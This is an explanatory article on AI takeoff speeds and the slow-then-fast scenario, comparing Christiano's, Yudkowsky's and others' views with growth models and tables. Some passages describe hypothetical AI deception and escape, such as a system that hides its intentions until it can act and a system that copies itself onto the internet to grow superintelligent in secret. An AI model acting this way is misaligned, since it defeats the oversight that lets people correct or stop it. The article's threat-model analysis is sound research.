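# Slow-then-fast AI takeoff

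## What is an AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. No takeoff has happened yet, and researchers disagree about whether one will, how long it would last and what the world would look like when it began. In a slow-then-fast takeoff, AI changes the world gradually for some years, and then progress becomes much faster because a different mechanism starts to drive it.

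The idea of a takeoff goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

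Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but a machine would only need to be better than people at designing machines to start the loop. The argument also doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. Each new machine might be only slightly better than its designer, or take longer to design than the one before, in which case machines would keep improving without an explosion. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but many people have since doubted this, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his own attempt to work out the pace.

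An intelligence explosion is self-reinforcing growth in AI ability, caused by AI improving AI. "Takeoff" is a broader term because it refers to a period of growth, whatever the cause. People could in principle take AI past human level by building larger and larger systems, with little help from the systems themselves. According to the glossary of LessWrong, the web forum that hosted much of this debate, a takeoff ends when AI could control the fate of civilization.

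The starting point is less clearly defined. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Real systems surpass people at some tasks long before others, so researchers also track narrower measures. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

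### Doubling times and kinds of growth

Most arguments about takeoff speed are about growth, and the easiest way to compare growth rates is by doubling time. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, while one that grows by 19% a year doubles in four.

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same. It is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks, even if it never falls below some limit. For example, doubling times of 20, 15, 12.5 and 11.25 years follow a pattern that keeps shrinking but never falls below ten. Growth is hyperbolic when the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes 20 years and each one after it takes half as long as the last, the total never reaches 40 years, however many doublings follow, and the curve approaches infinity at year 40.

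| Kind of growth | Successive doubling times (years) | Years for 5 doublings | Years for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 … | 100 | 200 |
| Faster than exponential, with a floor of 10 years | 20, 15, 12.5, 11.25, 10.6 … | 69 | 120 |
| Hyperbolic | 20, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | 38.8 | just under 40 |

A one-line equation produces either exponential or hyperbolic growth, depending on a single exponent. No physical quantity reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic trend must break before the date when it would do so. The trend is interesting because its growth comes so late. In the bottom row, the first doubling takes half of the total time before that date, while the sixth to tenth doublings together take little more than a year.

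Over the very long run, each doubling of world output has tended to take less time than the one before. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2017) listed these doublings using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took a thousand years, the one ending in 1860 took a hundred, and the one ending in 1975 took fifteen. The acceleration then stopped. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer. Christiano bet that the acceleration would eventually resume, and sketched a future in which doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and then half a year, the first ending in 2025 and the last in mid-2043. He had little idea whether the sequence would begin then or decades later, and he called the exercise speculative. This meant treating four decades of slowing growth as a pause. A reader replied that mainstream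 projections, including one from the OECD, showed growth continuing to decline, and that the slowdown might mean growth had already peaked.

### Two ways to call a takeoff slow or fast

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to strong superintelligence, by which he meant an intellect vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

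Bostrom also gave a rough formula for the pace of a takeoff, which *Superintelligence 6* reproduces in its summary of his chapter on the subject. The rate of improvement equals the effort going into making the system smarter divided by the difficulty of doing so, which Bostrom calls "recalcitrance". Good's loop raises the effort because the system begins to work on itself. Whether the takeoff is fast then depends on how quickly the effort grows compared with how quickly the remaining improvements get harder.

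The classes matter because the length of a takeoff affects what people could do during it. Over decades, governments can pass laws and engineers can test one generation of systems before building the next, but in an afternoon people can do little that they had not prepared beforehand. Clock time is still an imperfect guide to how much people could do. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* gives the example of a first human-level AI consisting of simulated people who kept their human values and ran at high speed. A takeoff of a few days might then contain years' worth of careful human thought. The post proposes measuring a takeoff by how much work towards making AI safe people could do before it ended. This is closer to what matters, but nobody has a good way to count that work.

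Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, used world output instead. By his test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a full four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. If the two intervals could overlap, any growing economy would pass, since every one-year doubling lies inside a longer interval in which output also doubled. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

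In his own sketch of the future, output doubles between 2040 and 2042, so it also doubles over the four years from 2038 to 2042. The first one-year doubling begins only after that. This is a slow takeoff by his test, even though the economy goes from doubling every five years to doubling every six months in little more than three years. For a takeoff to be fast by the same test, growth would have to stay near its usual 3% a year and then jump to 100% or more without spending several years around 20%.

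Kokotajlo applied a general form of the test to historical estimates, looking for times when output doubled over some period without ever having doubled beforehand over a period four times as long. He found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, and the Industrial Revolution did not qualify.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson turned the yes-or-no test into a scale by dividing each doubling time by the next one. He called ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In his data, the ratios were between 2 and 3 for the doublings from 1100 to 1913 and have stayed below 2 since. His best guess was that the arrival of advanced AI would bring a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. That would put the start of the transition in or near the range he called fast.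 He was far from sure, and also put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than one in five.

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how fast AI capabilities grow, while Christiano's test is based on how fast the economy grows. Davidson calls these capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff, and either can be faster than the other. If regulation kept very capable AI out of most industries for decades, a fast capabilities takeoff would lead to a slow impact takeoff. If regulation instead kept AI out of the economy until some system escaped the restrictions, the impact takeoff would be faster. Davidson thought impact was probably the more important question and the harder one to forecast. Other writers dispute whether world output is a good measure of takeoff.

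Writers also use the labels differently. A takeoff that Christiano would call slow may be over within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Ajeya Cotra makes the same point about physical technology in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, writing that even on the "slow" view, the world goes from automated science to something out of science fiction in a matter of years. "Slow takeoff" therefore does not mean a long, manageable transition. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about AI expect no takeoff at all.

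### Duration, smoothness and location

In debates about AI takeoff, people use "slow" and "fast" to describe how long the takeoff lasts, how smooth the progress is, or whether one project or the whole economy drives it.

The confusion between a takeoff's duration and its smoothness has annoyed people in the field for years. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a 2024 post, says its author had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time, when people who used the phrase often meant progress without jumps. The post adds that a smooth takeoff could well finish sooner, because AI that is useful at every stage speeds up work on the next, whereas in an abrupt takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until late on.

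A short takeoff can still be smooth, and a reply to the post gives an example. Suppose AI improves steadily with training computation, all the way to superintelligence. Training the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations, and training superintelligence takes 10³⁴, a little over three times as many. If developers scale up that much in a year, the takeoff would last one year, and a graph of ability against computation would have no jumps. A takeoff could also last thirty years and consist of a few sudden breakthroughs with long flat stretches in between.

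Whether a takeoff looks smooth also depends on what one measures and how finely. In an exchange about Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed over whether small steps in technology bring small steps in impact. Yudkowsky granted that there is always a precursor, but argued that it may have much less impact. An almost critical nuclear pile existed only an hour before the first pile went critical in Chicago, and it yielded hardly any power. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of their effect on the planet. Christiano's answer, which Yudkowsky quotes and disputes, is that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful, and qualities that engineers work on directly tend to improve in small steps. This is a fair reason to distrust the chimpanzee comparison, but it doesn't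 show that usefulness will rise smoothly in a technology nobody has built yet.

Christiano's essay opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, which it labels fast, with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. Speed and concentration often go together, because a short takeoff leaves rivals less time to copy the leader. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If ability doubles every five years, the leader is about 7% ahead, but if it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64, even though neither project made a jump. A lead that large could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

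A takeoff could begin across the whole economy and end with one project dominant. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on an AI safety wiki, lists a scenario of Kokotajlo's in which AI changes the world well before the critical threshold and no project suddenly leaps past the others, yet one still ends up far ahead. The table also includes an intelligence explosion in both Christiano's slow takeoff and Yudkowsky's sudden one. The difference it lists between the two explosions is whether AI has already changed the world when they start.

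## What is a slow-then-fast takeoff, and how does it differ from the usual fast one?

*Soft-hard takeoff*, a short note on Issa Rice's personal wiki, Issawiki, describes the slow-then-fast scenario. AI changes the world gradually until it has general intelligence somewhat below a person's, then crosses some threshold and takes off suddenly. Rice does not say what the threshold is.

His title joins two older terms. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* describes a soft takeoff as one in which an AI improves itself over years or decades, perhaps because its learning methods need more computing power than it has, or because it must wait for feedback from the real world. A hard takeoff is sudden. Rice thought "soft-hard takeoff" was a horrible name and wondered whether "continuous takeoff + FOOM/locality" would be better. "FOOM" is slang for an explosion in an AI's ability, and "locality" means it happens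 inside one project.

Suppose world output doubles in four years, growing 19% a year, because firms hand more and more work over to AI. People still do the hardest parts of AI research during these years. At the end of the fourth year, a system at one laboratory reaches about human level and takes over the work of improving itself. A week later it is far beyond human level.

The switch from the slow phase to the fast phase comes at the start of that week. Until then, progress depends on how quickly people improve AI and how quickly firms adopt it. Afterwards, it depends on how quickly the system can improve itself. The change would barely show in economic statistics at first, because an economy growing by 19% a year grows by only about a third of a percent in a week.

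Rice's slow phase happens before AI reaches human-level generality. Bostrom measures takeoff from human level onward, so he would count only the final week of the example as a takeoff. The term "slow-then-fast takeoff" covers both phases.

### Where the idea came from

Rice found only a few remarks that resembled his scenario. The closest is by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. In the comment that Issawiki quotes, Drexler wrote that a fast takeoff, if one happens, is likely to begin in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". Many, but not all, of the strategic questions would then be the same as in a slow takeoff.

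Drexler's reason, which had little to do with economic growth, was that AI would be powerful enough to be decisive in the hands of clever people with plenty of resources long before it reached a high level by itself. He found it extremely implausible that humanity would face high-level AI without passing through this stage. In his view, people who still expected a fast takeoff from weak beginnings had either failed to learn from the course of AI development or failed to imagine how others could exploit intermediate systems. He described what the world would be like if a fast takeoff began, but did not predict that one would happen.

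Rice also quotes a remark that "continuous takeoff" describes what happens before the point at which people expect a fast takeoff to start. Someone can therefore expect serious problems from AI well before that point and still agree that takeoff will be fast once the conditions for a fast takeoff are in place. Rice guesses that this is the same idea as his own.

The essay from which he took the remark defends a somewhat different picture of the future, in which AI speeds up AI research a little, then more, and then enormously, all along a single accelerating trend. The essay reserves the word "discontinuous" for a switch to a new kind of growth, which is what a slow-then-fast takeoff involves. The remark shows that a gradual beginning is compatible with a fast end, but the essay argues against a sudden change between them.

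The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris addressed one part of the scenario. He asked why people didn't discuss how narrow AI, which handles only certain kinds of task, might radically transform the world before general AI did. He suggested that Drexler's proposal for "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialized systems together do what people expect of a general one, might be one such discussion.

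Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher, doubted that the first AI able to perform a "pivotal act" would be a fully general reasoner. A pivotal act is one that decisively changes humanity's situation, such as stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI. He compared such an AI to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which in some sense reasons about the consequences of its moves but has no concept of consequences in the physical world. An AI with similar limits could still cause great trouble if its domain were broad enough.

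Rice found support for the same possibility in an essay about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 could imitate a novelist's style but failed language tests that children pass. If many other human skills are like writing in this way, AI could greatly change the world without understanding much of it. This would explain how the slow phase could bring dramatic change before AI crossed a threshold.

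Kokotajlo modeled how far a leading project could get ahead of its rivals, but pointed out that his model left out the intelligence explosion, which belongs to the fast phase. If each innovation helps a project find the next one sooner, the leader's advantage grows even faster than in his model.

### A sudden takeoff in an ordinary world

In the usual fast takeoff, little of this happens beforehand. Yudkowsky argued for this kind of takeoff in his 2008 essay "Hard Takeoff", part of his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected a population of AIs to emerge. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Yudkowsky instead expected a single AI to become so capable, so quickly, that the rest of the world could not control it. He proposed that the cause would be recursive self-improvement, the kind of loop Good had described, but later suggested that a sudden takeoff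 could happen without it.

Christiano described the fast view as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. When Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay in 2021, he rejected this description and said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died and the AI turned the world into paperclips, a stock example of a goal with no value to people. At that rate, the economy in the invented example would grow by only 22% over the four years before the final week.

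One reason Yudkowsky gave for expecting earlier AI to matter so little was that technology is often not what holds the economy back. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time went on bureaucracy, so designing it in an hour would hardly help. Similarly, AI might become good enough to drive cars and still not be allowed on the road. He expected economic growth to stay on its usual trend until an AI could get around such obstacles altogether.

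Yudkowsky added newer examples to those of the nuclear pile and the chimpanzee. In each, a precursor had little impact because it fell short of some threshold. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. He also asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and was now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

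Some thresholds could depend on what the AI or its operators want to hide. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean has a reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that can hide all of it may act at once. Operators also have a reason to wait if they know that a demonstration would attract unwelcome attention without giving them a decisive result. In either case, outsiders would see little change until the wait ended.

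Yudkowsky sketched how the last stage might go. A laboratory uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, where it helps a little with building smaller AIs. The next version works on itself and becomes much better at redesigning AI. The excited developers give it ten times as much computing time, and it produces a system with much deeper general ability. That system realizes that it should hide from people, copies itself elsewhere on the internet and becomes superintelligent in secret. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility, offered as a counterexample to the idea that an AI with nearly all the right parts must already have changed the world.

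His argument about bureaucracy is a good reason to expect economic growth to lag behind AI, but it doesn't cover every case he needs it to. It applies to vaccines and cars because people need permission to sell them. A government using AI for espionage, or a criminal group using it to break into computers, would not wait for a regulator. Drexler's claim is about this kind of use. AI could therefore make the world much more dangerous before the switch, even if growth stayed at 5%.

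### A gradual takeoff in a transformed world

Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and argued that this version would transform the world almost as much. For example, before there is AI that could make the economy grow by 100% a year, there would be AI that could make it grow by 50%. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

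The essay on continuity that Rice quotes gives historical examples of this pattern. By the 15th century, the arquebus, an early gun, was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Guns then improved through many separate inventions. Powered flight arrived more abruptly, partly because few people were working on it and a small team could make several of the necessary breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons required combining many breakthroughs before a chain reaction could happen at all.

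A huge number of people now work on AI, so the aircraft example is a poor guide. The nuclear example is harder to dismiss. AI research would resemble it if some ability were almost useless until all of its parts were in place. The general history of technology makes this less likely but can't rule it out for a particular technology.

A related argument for a gradual takeoff assumes that AI gets steadily faster at research. If so, it will begin to take over research from people when it is about as fast as they are, not a thousand times faster, because it would have begun before reaching that speed. The argument fails if something holds AI back until it is much better than people, such as a law against using it or one essential task that it cannot do.

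In Christiano's picture, the leading project has serious rivals. As Rice reconstructs the reasoning, the runners-up have AI that is almost as capable, so they can defend themselves fairly well and will soon reach the leader's current level. The leader will have advanced by then, but not far enough to dominate everyone. The argument holds only while progress is slow enough that a short delay means a small gap in ability.

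Christiano summed up his view by saying that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky objected to the word "sooner". AI would have a large impact earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they might also expect the large impact to come later, as measured from 2021. Similarly, the slow phase of a slow-then-fast takeoff can be long without starting soon.

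### Three stories compared

The table compares the three stories. Christiano's gradual takeoff has no switch, so the first row of its column describes the world as AI begins to go far beyond human level.

| | Usual fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Slow-then-fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| World at the switch | Close to normal, with economic growth still in single digits | Already transformed, with growth accelerating | Already transformed by AI below human generality |
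| Usefulness of earlier AI | Small outside a few fields | Almost as great as that of the AI that follows | Great, but far less than that of AI after the switch |
| Leader's margin | Enormous | Small, because rivals have similar systems | Small before the switch, perhaps enormous after it |
| Warning | Little that most people would recognize | Years of visible change that lead up to the final stage | Years of visible change, but perhaps no sign of when the switch will come |
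| Length of the fast phase | Minutes to months, depending on the author | Several years, as part of one long acceleration | Possibly as short as in the usual fast takeoff |

A slow-then-fast takeoff could surprise people most by changing how much the leader's margin matters. Suppose a second laboratory in the invented example is a month behind the leader. For four years this hardly matters, and customers may not notice which laboratory is ahead. When the leader's system becomes far better than any person, the second laboratory's system is still more than three weeks from human level. The gap is still a month, but that is now long enough for the leader to do things that nobody else can.

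The warning is also less useful than it looks. After four years of 19% growth, everyone would accept that AI was changing the world, but they might reasonably expect the fifth year to resemble the fourth. Rice reviews the advantages Christiano hoped a slow takeoff would bring and doubts that all of them would survive a switch to a fast one, partly because the AI after the switch might be very different from the AI people had learned to handle.

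### Do Yudkowsky and Christiano contradict each other?

In Issawiki, Rice read Yudkowsky as writing about how fast a takeoff goes once it has begun, and Christiano as writing about the years before. He therefore called the contrast between "soft" and "hard" misleading. He wanted people to say what the world would look like before the takeoff and, separately, how fast the takeoff would be.

The two men agree on a good deal. Rice thought that even Christiano would expect the owner of a "seed AI", a system already capable of improving itself, to win suddenly if it were dropped into today's world, where nobody else has anything similar. But Christiano expects that by the time such a system exists, many other people will have systems nearly as good, so its owner will not win. Christiano wrote that the disagreement was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He imagined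 people making their plans in a world where "everything is already going crazy", while others imagined a world like that of 2018 in which somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

But the 2021 exchange shows that Yudkowsky also had a view about the years before the final stage. He expected growth to stay near 5% until then, which conflicts with Christiano's prediction that output would first double within four years. They also disagreed about the final stage, since Christiano thought a sudden victory for one project was unlikely in the world he expected. Rice was right that there are two separate questions, but Yudkowsky and Christiano gave different answers to both.

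A slow-then-fast takeoff combines the dramatic slow phase that Christiano expected with the sudden leap that Yudkowsky expected at the end. These are consistent, but each man's reasoning counts against the other's phase. If slightly worse AI is always almost as useful as slightly better AI, as Christiano argued, the slow phase should not end in a sudden leap. Yudkowsky argued that bureaucracy and technical thresholds keep early AI from having much effect, in which case there should be no dramatic slow phase. Anyone who expects both phases has to explain why Christiano's rule would hold for years, across much of the economy, and then fail.

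One possible explanation is that some jobs need more capable AI than others. A reader of the essay on continuity asked whether it is easier to build an AI teacher or an AI that does AI research. If teaching, medicine and office work are easier to automate, AI could transform them before it could take over its own development. If AI research is easier, a laboratory could set off an intelligence explosion while schools and hospitals still worked much as they do now. A second reader added that a laboratory might apply a promising new method to its own research first anyway, because its staff know that work and don't need to design or market a product.

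Even if AI research does come late, that alone would not make a slow takeoff turn fast. In a 2018 discussion of Christiano's essay, a reader suggested that recursive self-improvement should change the shape of the growth curve, even if it caused no immediate jump. Another replied that by the time an AI can decide to design better chips for itself, people will already be working as hard as they can on better chips, with the help of slightly less general AI. A convincing case for a slow-then-fast takeoff needs to explain where the change in the curve would then come from, and Rice's note does not address this.

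### What Christiano and Kokotajlo expected in 2021

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30%. He gave 10 to 20% to the "crazier" kind of world Yudkowsky imagined. He thought it would be hard to go much higher without neglecting other strange possibilities he considered about as likely, including a future in which growth never explodes.

Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30% probability, but he must have given a slow one less than the 70% that readers attributed to him. The remaining 70% also covers futures in which output never doubles within a year. He mentioned one in which a single dominant power stops economic growth before it becomes fast enough to double output in four years.

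He also initially described the test as strict enough to rule out any plausible historical precedent, but accepted that this was wrong after someone pointed out the two cases around the beginnings of agriculture. He then said that a fast takeoff would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He remained suspicious of the ancient figures and expected later estimates to make those accelerations look gentler.

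Kokotajlo's odds were the reverse, with 70% for a fast takeoff and 30% for a slow one. He was using what he called the intuitive definition, and he said his figure for a fast takeoff would rise to about 85% under Christiano's test.

He cited an argument by Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, for the higher figure. Bensinger listed what must happen for a takeoff to count as slow under the test. AI must become capable enough to double the economy in four years without leading to superintelligence before those four years end. People must choose to build that kind of AI and use it across many industries, and regulators must let them. World output must later double within a single year, so AI must not have destroyed the world before then.

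This list is useful, but any future can look unlikely if it's divided into enough steps, and these steps are closely related. If AI could double the economy in four years, many people would want to build and use it, and governments would face pressure to allow it. Bensinger's point about time is stronger. Anyone who expects superintelligence within four years, while the economy is still growing at its usual rate, leaves almost no time for a four-year doubling first.

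Neither Christiano's nor Kokotajlo's figures give the probability of a slow-then-fast takeoff. Christiano's test depends only on world output, not on whether a new mechanism caused the final acceleration, so it would count a future like the invented example as a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo's intuitive definition might count the same future as a fast one.

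## Can one unchanging process look slow and then fast?

Exponential growth can look nearly flat on a graph for years and then shoot upward, even though the underlying process hasn't changed. Something that doubles every year for ten years gains slightly more in the tenth year than in the first nine combined, so the curve seems to take off near the end. On a graph covering twenty years of the same growth, the tenth year looks flat and the takeoff seems to come near year twenty.

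Doubling times are harder to misread, since here they stay at 12 months throughout. But some unchanging processes double faster and faster. A takeoff is slow-then-fast only if the fast phase has its own mechanism, and neither a steep curve nor shrinking doubling times are enough to establish that.

### The growth equation

Many models of an intelligence explosion use one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

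A is AI ability on some numerical scale, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which ability grows at time t. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how strongly ability speeds up its own growth. When p = 0, ability has no effect on the speed and rises by the same amount every year. When p = 1, doubling ability doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. When p = 2, doubling ability quadruples the speed.

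Each doubling adds twice as much ability as the one before. Ability is also twice as high at each corresponding point, so it grows 2^p times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long as the one before.

If p is above 1, this factor is less than 1 and growth is hyperbolic, meaning the curve approaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The time from the start to the singularity is the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(1−p). With a first doubling of 12 months, the singularity comes after about 75 months if p = 1.25, but only after about 145 years if p = 1.01. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any exponent even slightly above 1 produces a singularity, though perhaps a very distant one. The value of p in AI research depends partly on how quickly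 new ideas get harder to find.

### Three series of doubling times

The table shows three ways in which growth could speed up. Each begins with a doubling that takes 12 months.

| What happens | Successive doubling times (months) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| One unchanging curve with p = 1.25 | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1, 6.0 … | 75 months after the start |
| p changes from 1 to 2 after four doublings | 12, 12, 12, 12, 8.7, 4.3, 2.2 … | 17.3 months after the change |
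| Speed jumps tenfold after four doublings, with p = 1 throughout | 12, 12, 12, 12, 1.2, 1.2 … | None |

On the unchanging curve, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last. The speedup looks gentle at first, but by the sixteenth doubling, a doubling takes less than a month. Doublings five to eight repeat the first four at twice the speed, so there is still only one phase, and any date chosen as the start of a "fast phase" would be arbitrary.

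When the exponent changes from 1 to 2, ability is at first growing exactly as fast as it was just before, but its growth speed now rises with the square of ability instead of in proportion to it. The next doubling therefore takes 12/(2 ln 2) months, or about 8.7, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. A graph of ability would show no corner at the change, and no one could predict the change from the four earlier doublings.

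This is the clearest case of two phases of different kinds. Ability would have kept doubling every 12 months indefinitely under the old rule, but under the new one each doubling takes less time than the one before.

A tenfold jump in speed produces two phases with the same kind of growth at different paces. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 1.2 and stays there. Whether this counts as a slow-then-fast takeoff depends on why the speed jumped, which the curve doesn't show. If a laboratory just hired many more people and bought many more chips, the old mechanism would be running faster. If AI replaced the laboratory's human researchers, a new mechanism would have taken over, even though p would still be 1.

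Davidson's scale, which divides each doubling time by the next, would classify these cases differently. The ratio on an unchanging curve is 2^(p−1), so his cutoffs of 2 and 4 correspond to exponents of 2 and 3. If the three series measured world output, he would call the tenfold jump fast and the change of exponent slow, because the latter's ratios never exceed 2. It is reasonable to measure how abruptly growth speeds up, as his scale does, but the scale can miss a change that leads to a singularity within a year and a half.

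Real data are rarely detailed enough to tell such curves apart. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes a finding by the research organization METR that, as of October 2026, the AI company Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. As the essay reports it, the figure compares two periods, and any of these types of curve could produce a twofold increase between them.

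### One equation with two mechanisms

A change of mechanism doesn't require a change of equation. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. People add to knowledge at a steady rate of 1, and computers add to it at a rate equal to their speed, V. These assumptions imply that

dV/dt = V + V²

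While V is small, people produce nearly all the new knowledge, the V² term hardly matters, and speed grows exponentially. As V grows, computers produce more of the knowledge, until they produce nearly all of it and the V² term dominates. The same equation applies throughout, while the effective exponent rises gradually from 1 to 2.

Suppose that people working alone would double computer speed every 12 months, and that computers supply about 1.5% of new knowledge at the start. Successive doublings then take 11.7, 11.5, 11.0, 10.2, 8.8, 7.0, 5.0, 3.2, 1.8 and 1.0 months. The computers' share of the work doubles every 12 months, so the singularity comes 12 months after that share reaches half.

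Moravec thought the assumed link between knowledge and speed was "surely too optimistic", partly because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. His equations still produced a singularity with weaker links, such as speed growing as the square of knowledge. If speed grew only in proportion to knowledge, they produced exponential growth instead.

Computers have long helped people design better computers without much visible acceleration, which is what the model predicts while V is small. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to chip progress if Intel's engineers had much slower or much faster computers on their desks. He guessed that the usual doubling time of 18 months would become 19 or 17 months, because computing speed wasn't what held the engineers back.

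Moravec's model contains two mechanisms, since people do the work at the beginning and computers do it at the end, but there is no sharp switch between them. The computers' share takes two years to rise from an eighth to a half, and growth speeds up throughout. Counting equations therefore doesn't settle whether a takeoff has two phases. It is more useful to ask whether a different cause takes over, and how long that takes.

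### Faster than exponential, but without a singularity

With the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation.

Ord replaces kA^p with a general function, f(A), which gives the speed of growth at each level of ability. The time needed for any small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time needed to reach infinite ability. If that total is finite, a singularity occurs after that much time. Otherwise there is none, even if growth keeps accelerating.

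His main example is f(A) = A log A. The growth rate is proportional to log A, which keeps rising, so A grows faster than exponentially, but it does not reach infinity in finite time. Log A grows exponentially, which makes A a double exponential, or an exponential of an exponential.

This kind of growth can be extremely fast. If ability starts at 2 and first doubles in 12 months, the next doublings take 7.0, 5.0, 3.9 and 3.2 months. These times shrink faster than the doubling times of the curve with p = 1.25. By the time that curve reached its singularity at 75 months, ability growing as A log A would have doubled about 77 times. Someone who had seen only the first five doublings of each might easily guess wrong about which one would reach a singularity.

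Growth of the form A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of A, because researchers could learn a little from one another. Ord considers this plausible but admits that the range of such functions is narrow. Moravec had already found that squaring the logarithmic factor in a very similar equation restores the singularity. If growth followed a smooth equation, doubling times that shrank towards zero would usually point to a singularity.

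### Generation time

The case against a singularity is stronger once the model includes delays. A smooth equation assumes that every gain in ability immediately helps to produce the next one. But people or AI systems must design a new system, build it and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time.

He compares it to the howl of a microphone placed too close to a speaker. With 30 meters between them, the sound would take about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume would rise in steps, each lasting about that long. The steps are too short to matter much in a concert hall, but a step in AI development may last months or years.

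A singularity is impossible with a fixed generation time, because only a finite number of trips fit into a finite period and each trip adds a finite amount. For example, with p = 2, k = 1, time measured in years and ability starting at 1, the smooth equation reaches infinity at the end of the first year. If each trip takes a year, ability has only reached 2 by then. It still grows explosively, reaching 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next four years.

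Doubling times would be a misleading measure of this process. They average 12, 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months in the five successive years. The last few nearly match those after the change of exponent in the table, where the curve reaches infinity within 17.3 months. The generation time shows the difference, because in this process it is still a year.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions are met. First, generation times must shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Shrinking to zero isn't sufficient, because generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, have an infinite sum. Generation times that halve on every trip have a finite sum, like the doubling times in hyperbolic growth. Second, ability must grow without limit over the infinitely many trips. This condition is easier to meet, since adding the same amount on every trip is enough.

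Ord illustrates this kind of singularity by simplifying a model from AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In the simplified model, AI does all the work of making computers faster and runs on those computers, so each doubling of their speed halves the time AI needs for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third half a year, and the infinite series ends after four years.

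In Solomonoff's original version, AI gradually joins a community of human computer scientists who halve the cost of computing every four years. The date of the singularity depends on how much people spend on AI. He calculated that it would come in less than five years at the highest level of spending he considered, about 11 years at a tenth of that and about 21 years at a hundredth. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but he thought the AI community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years.

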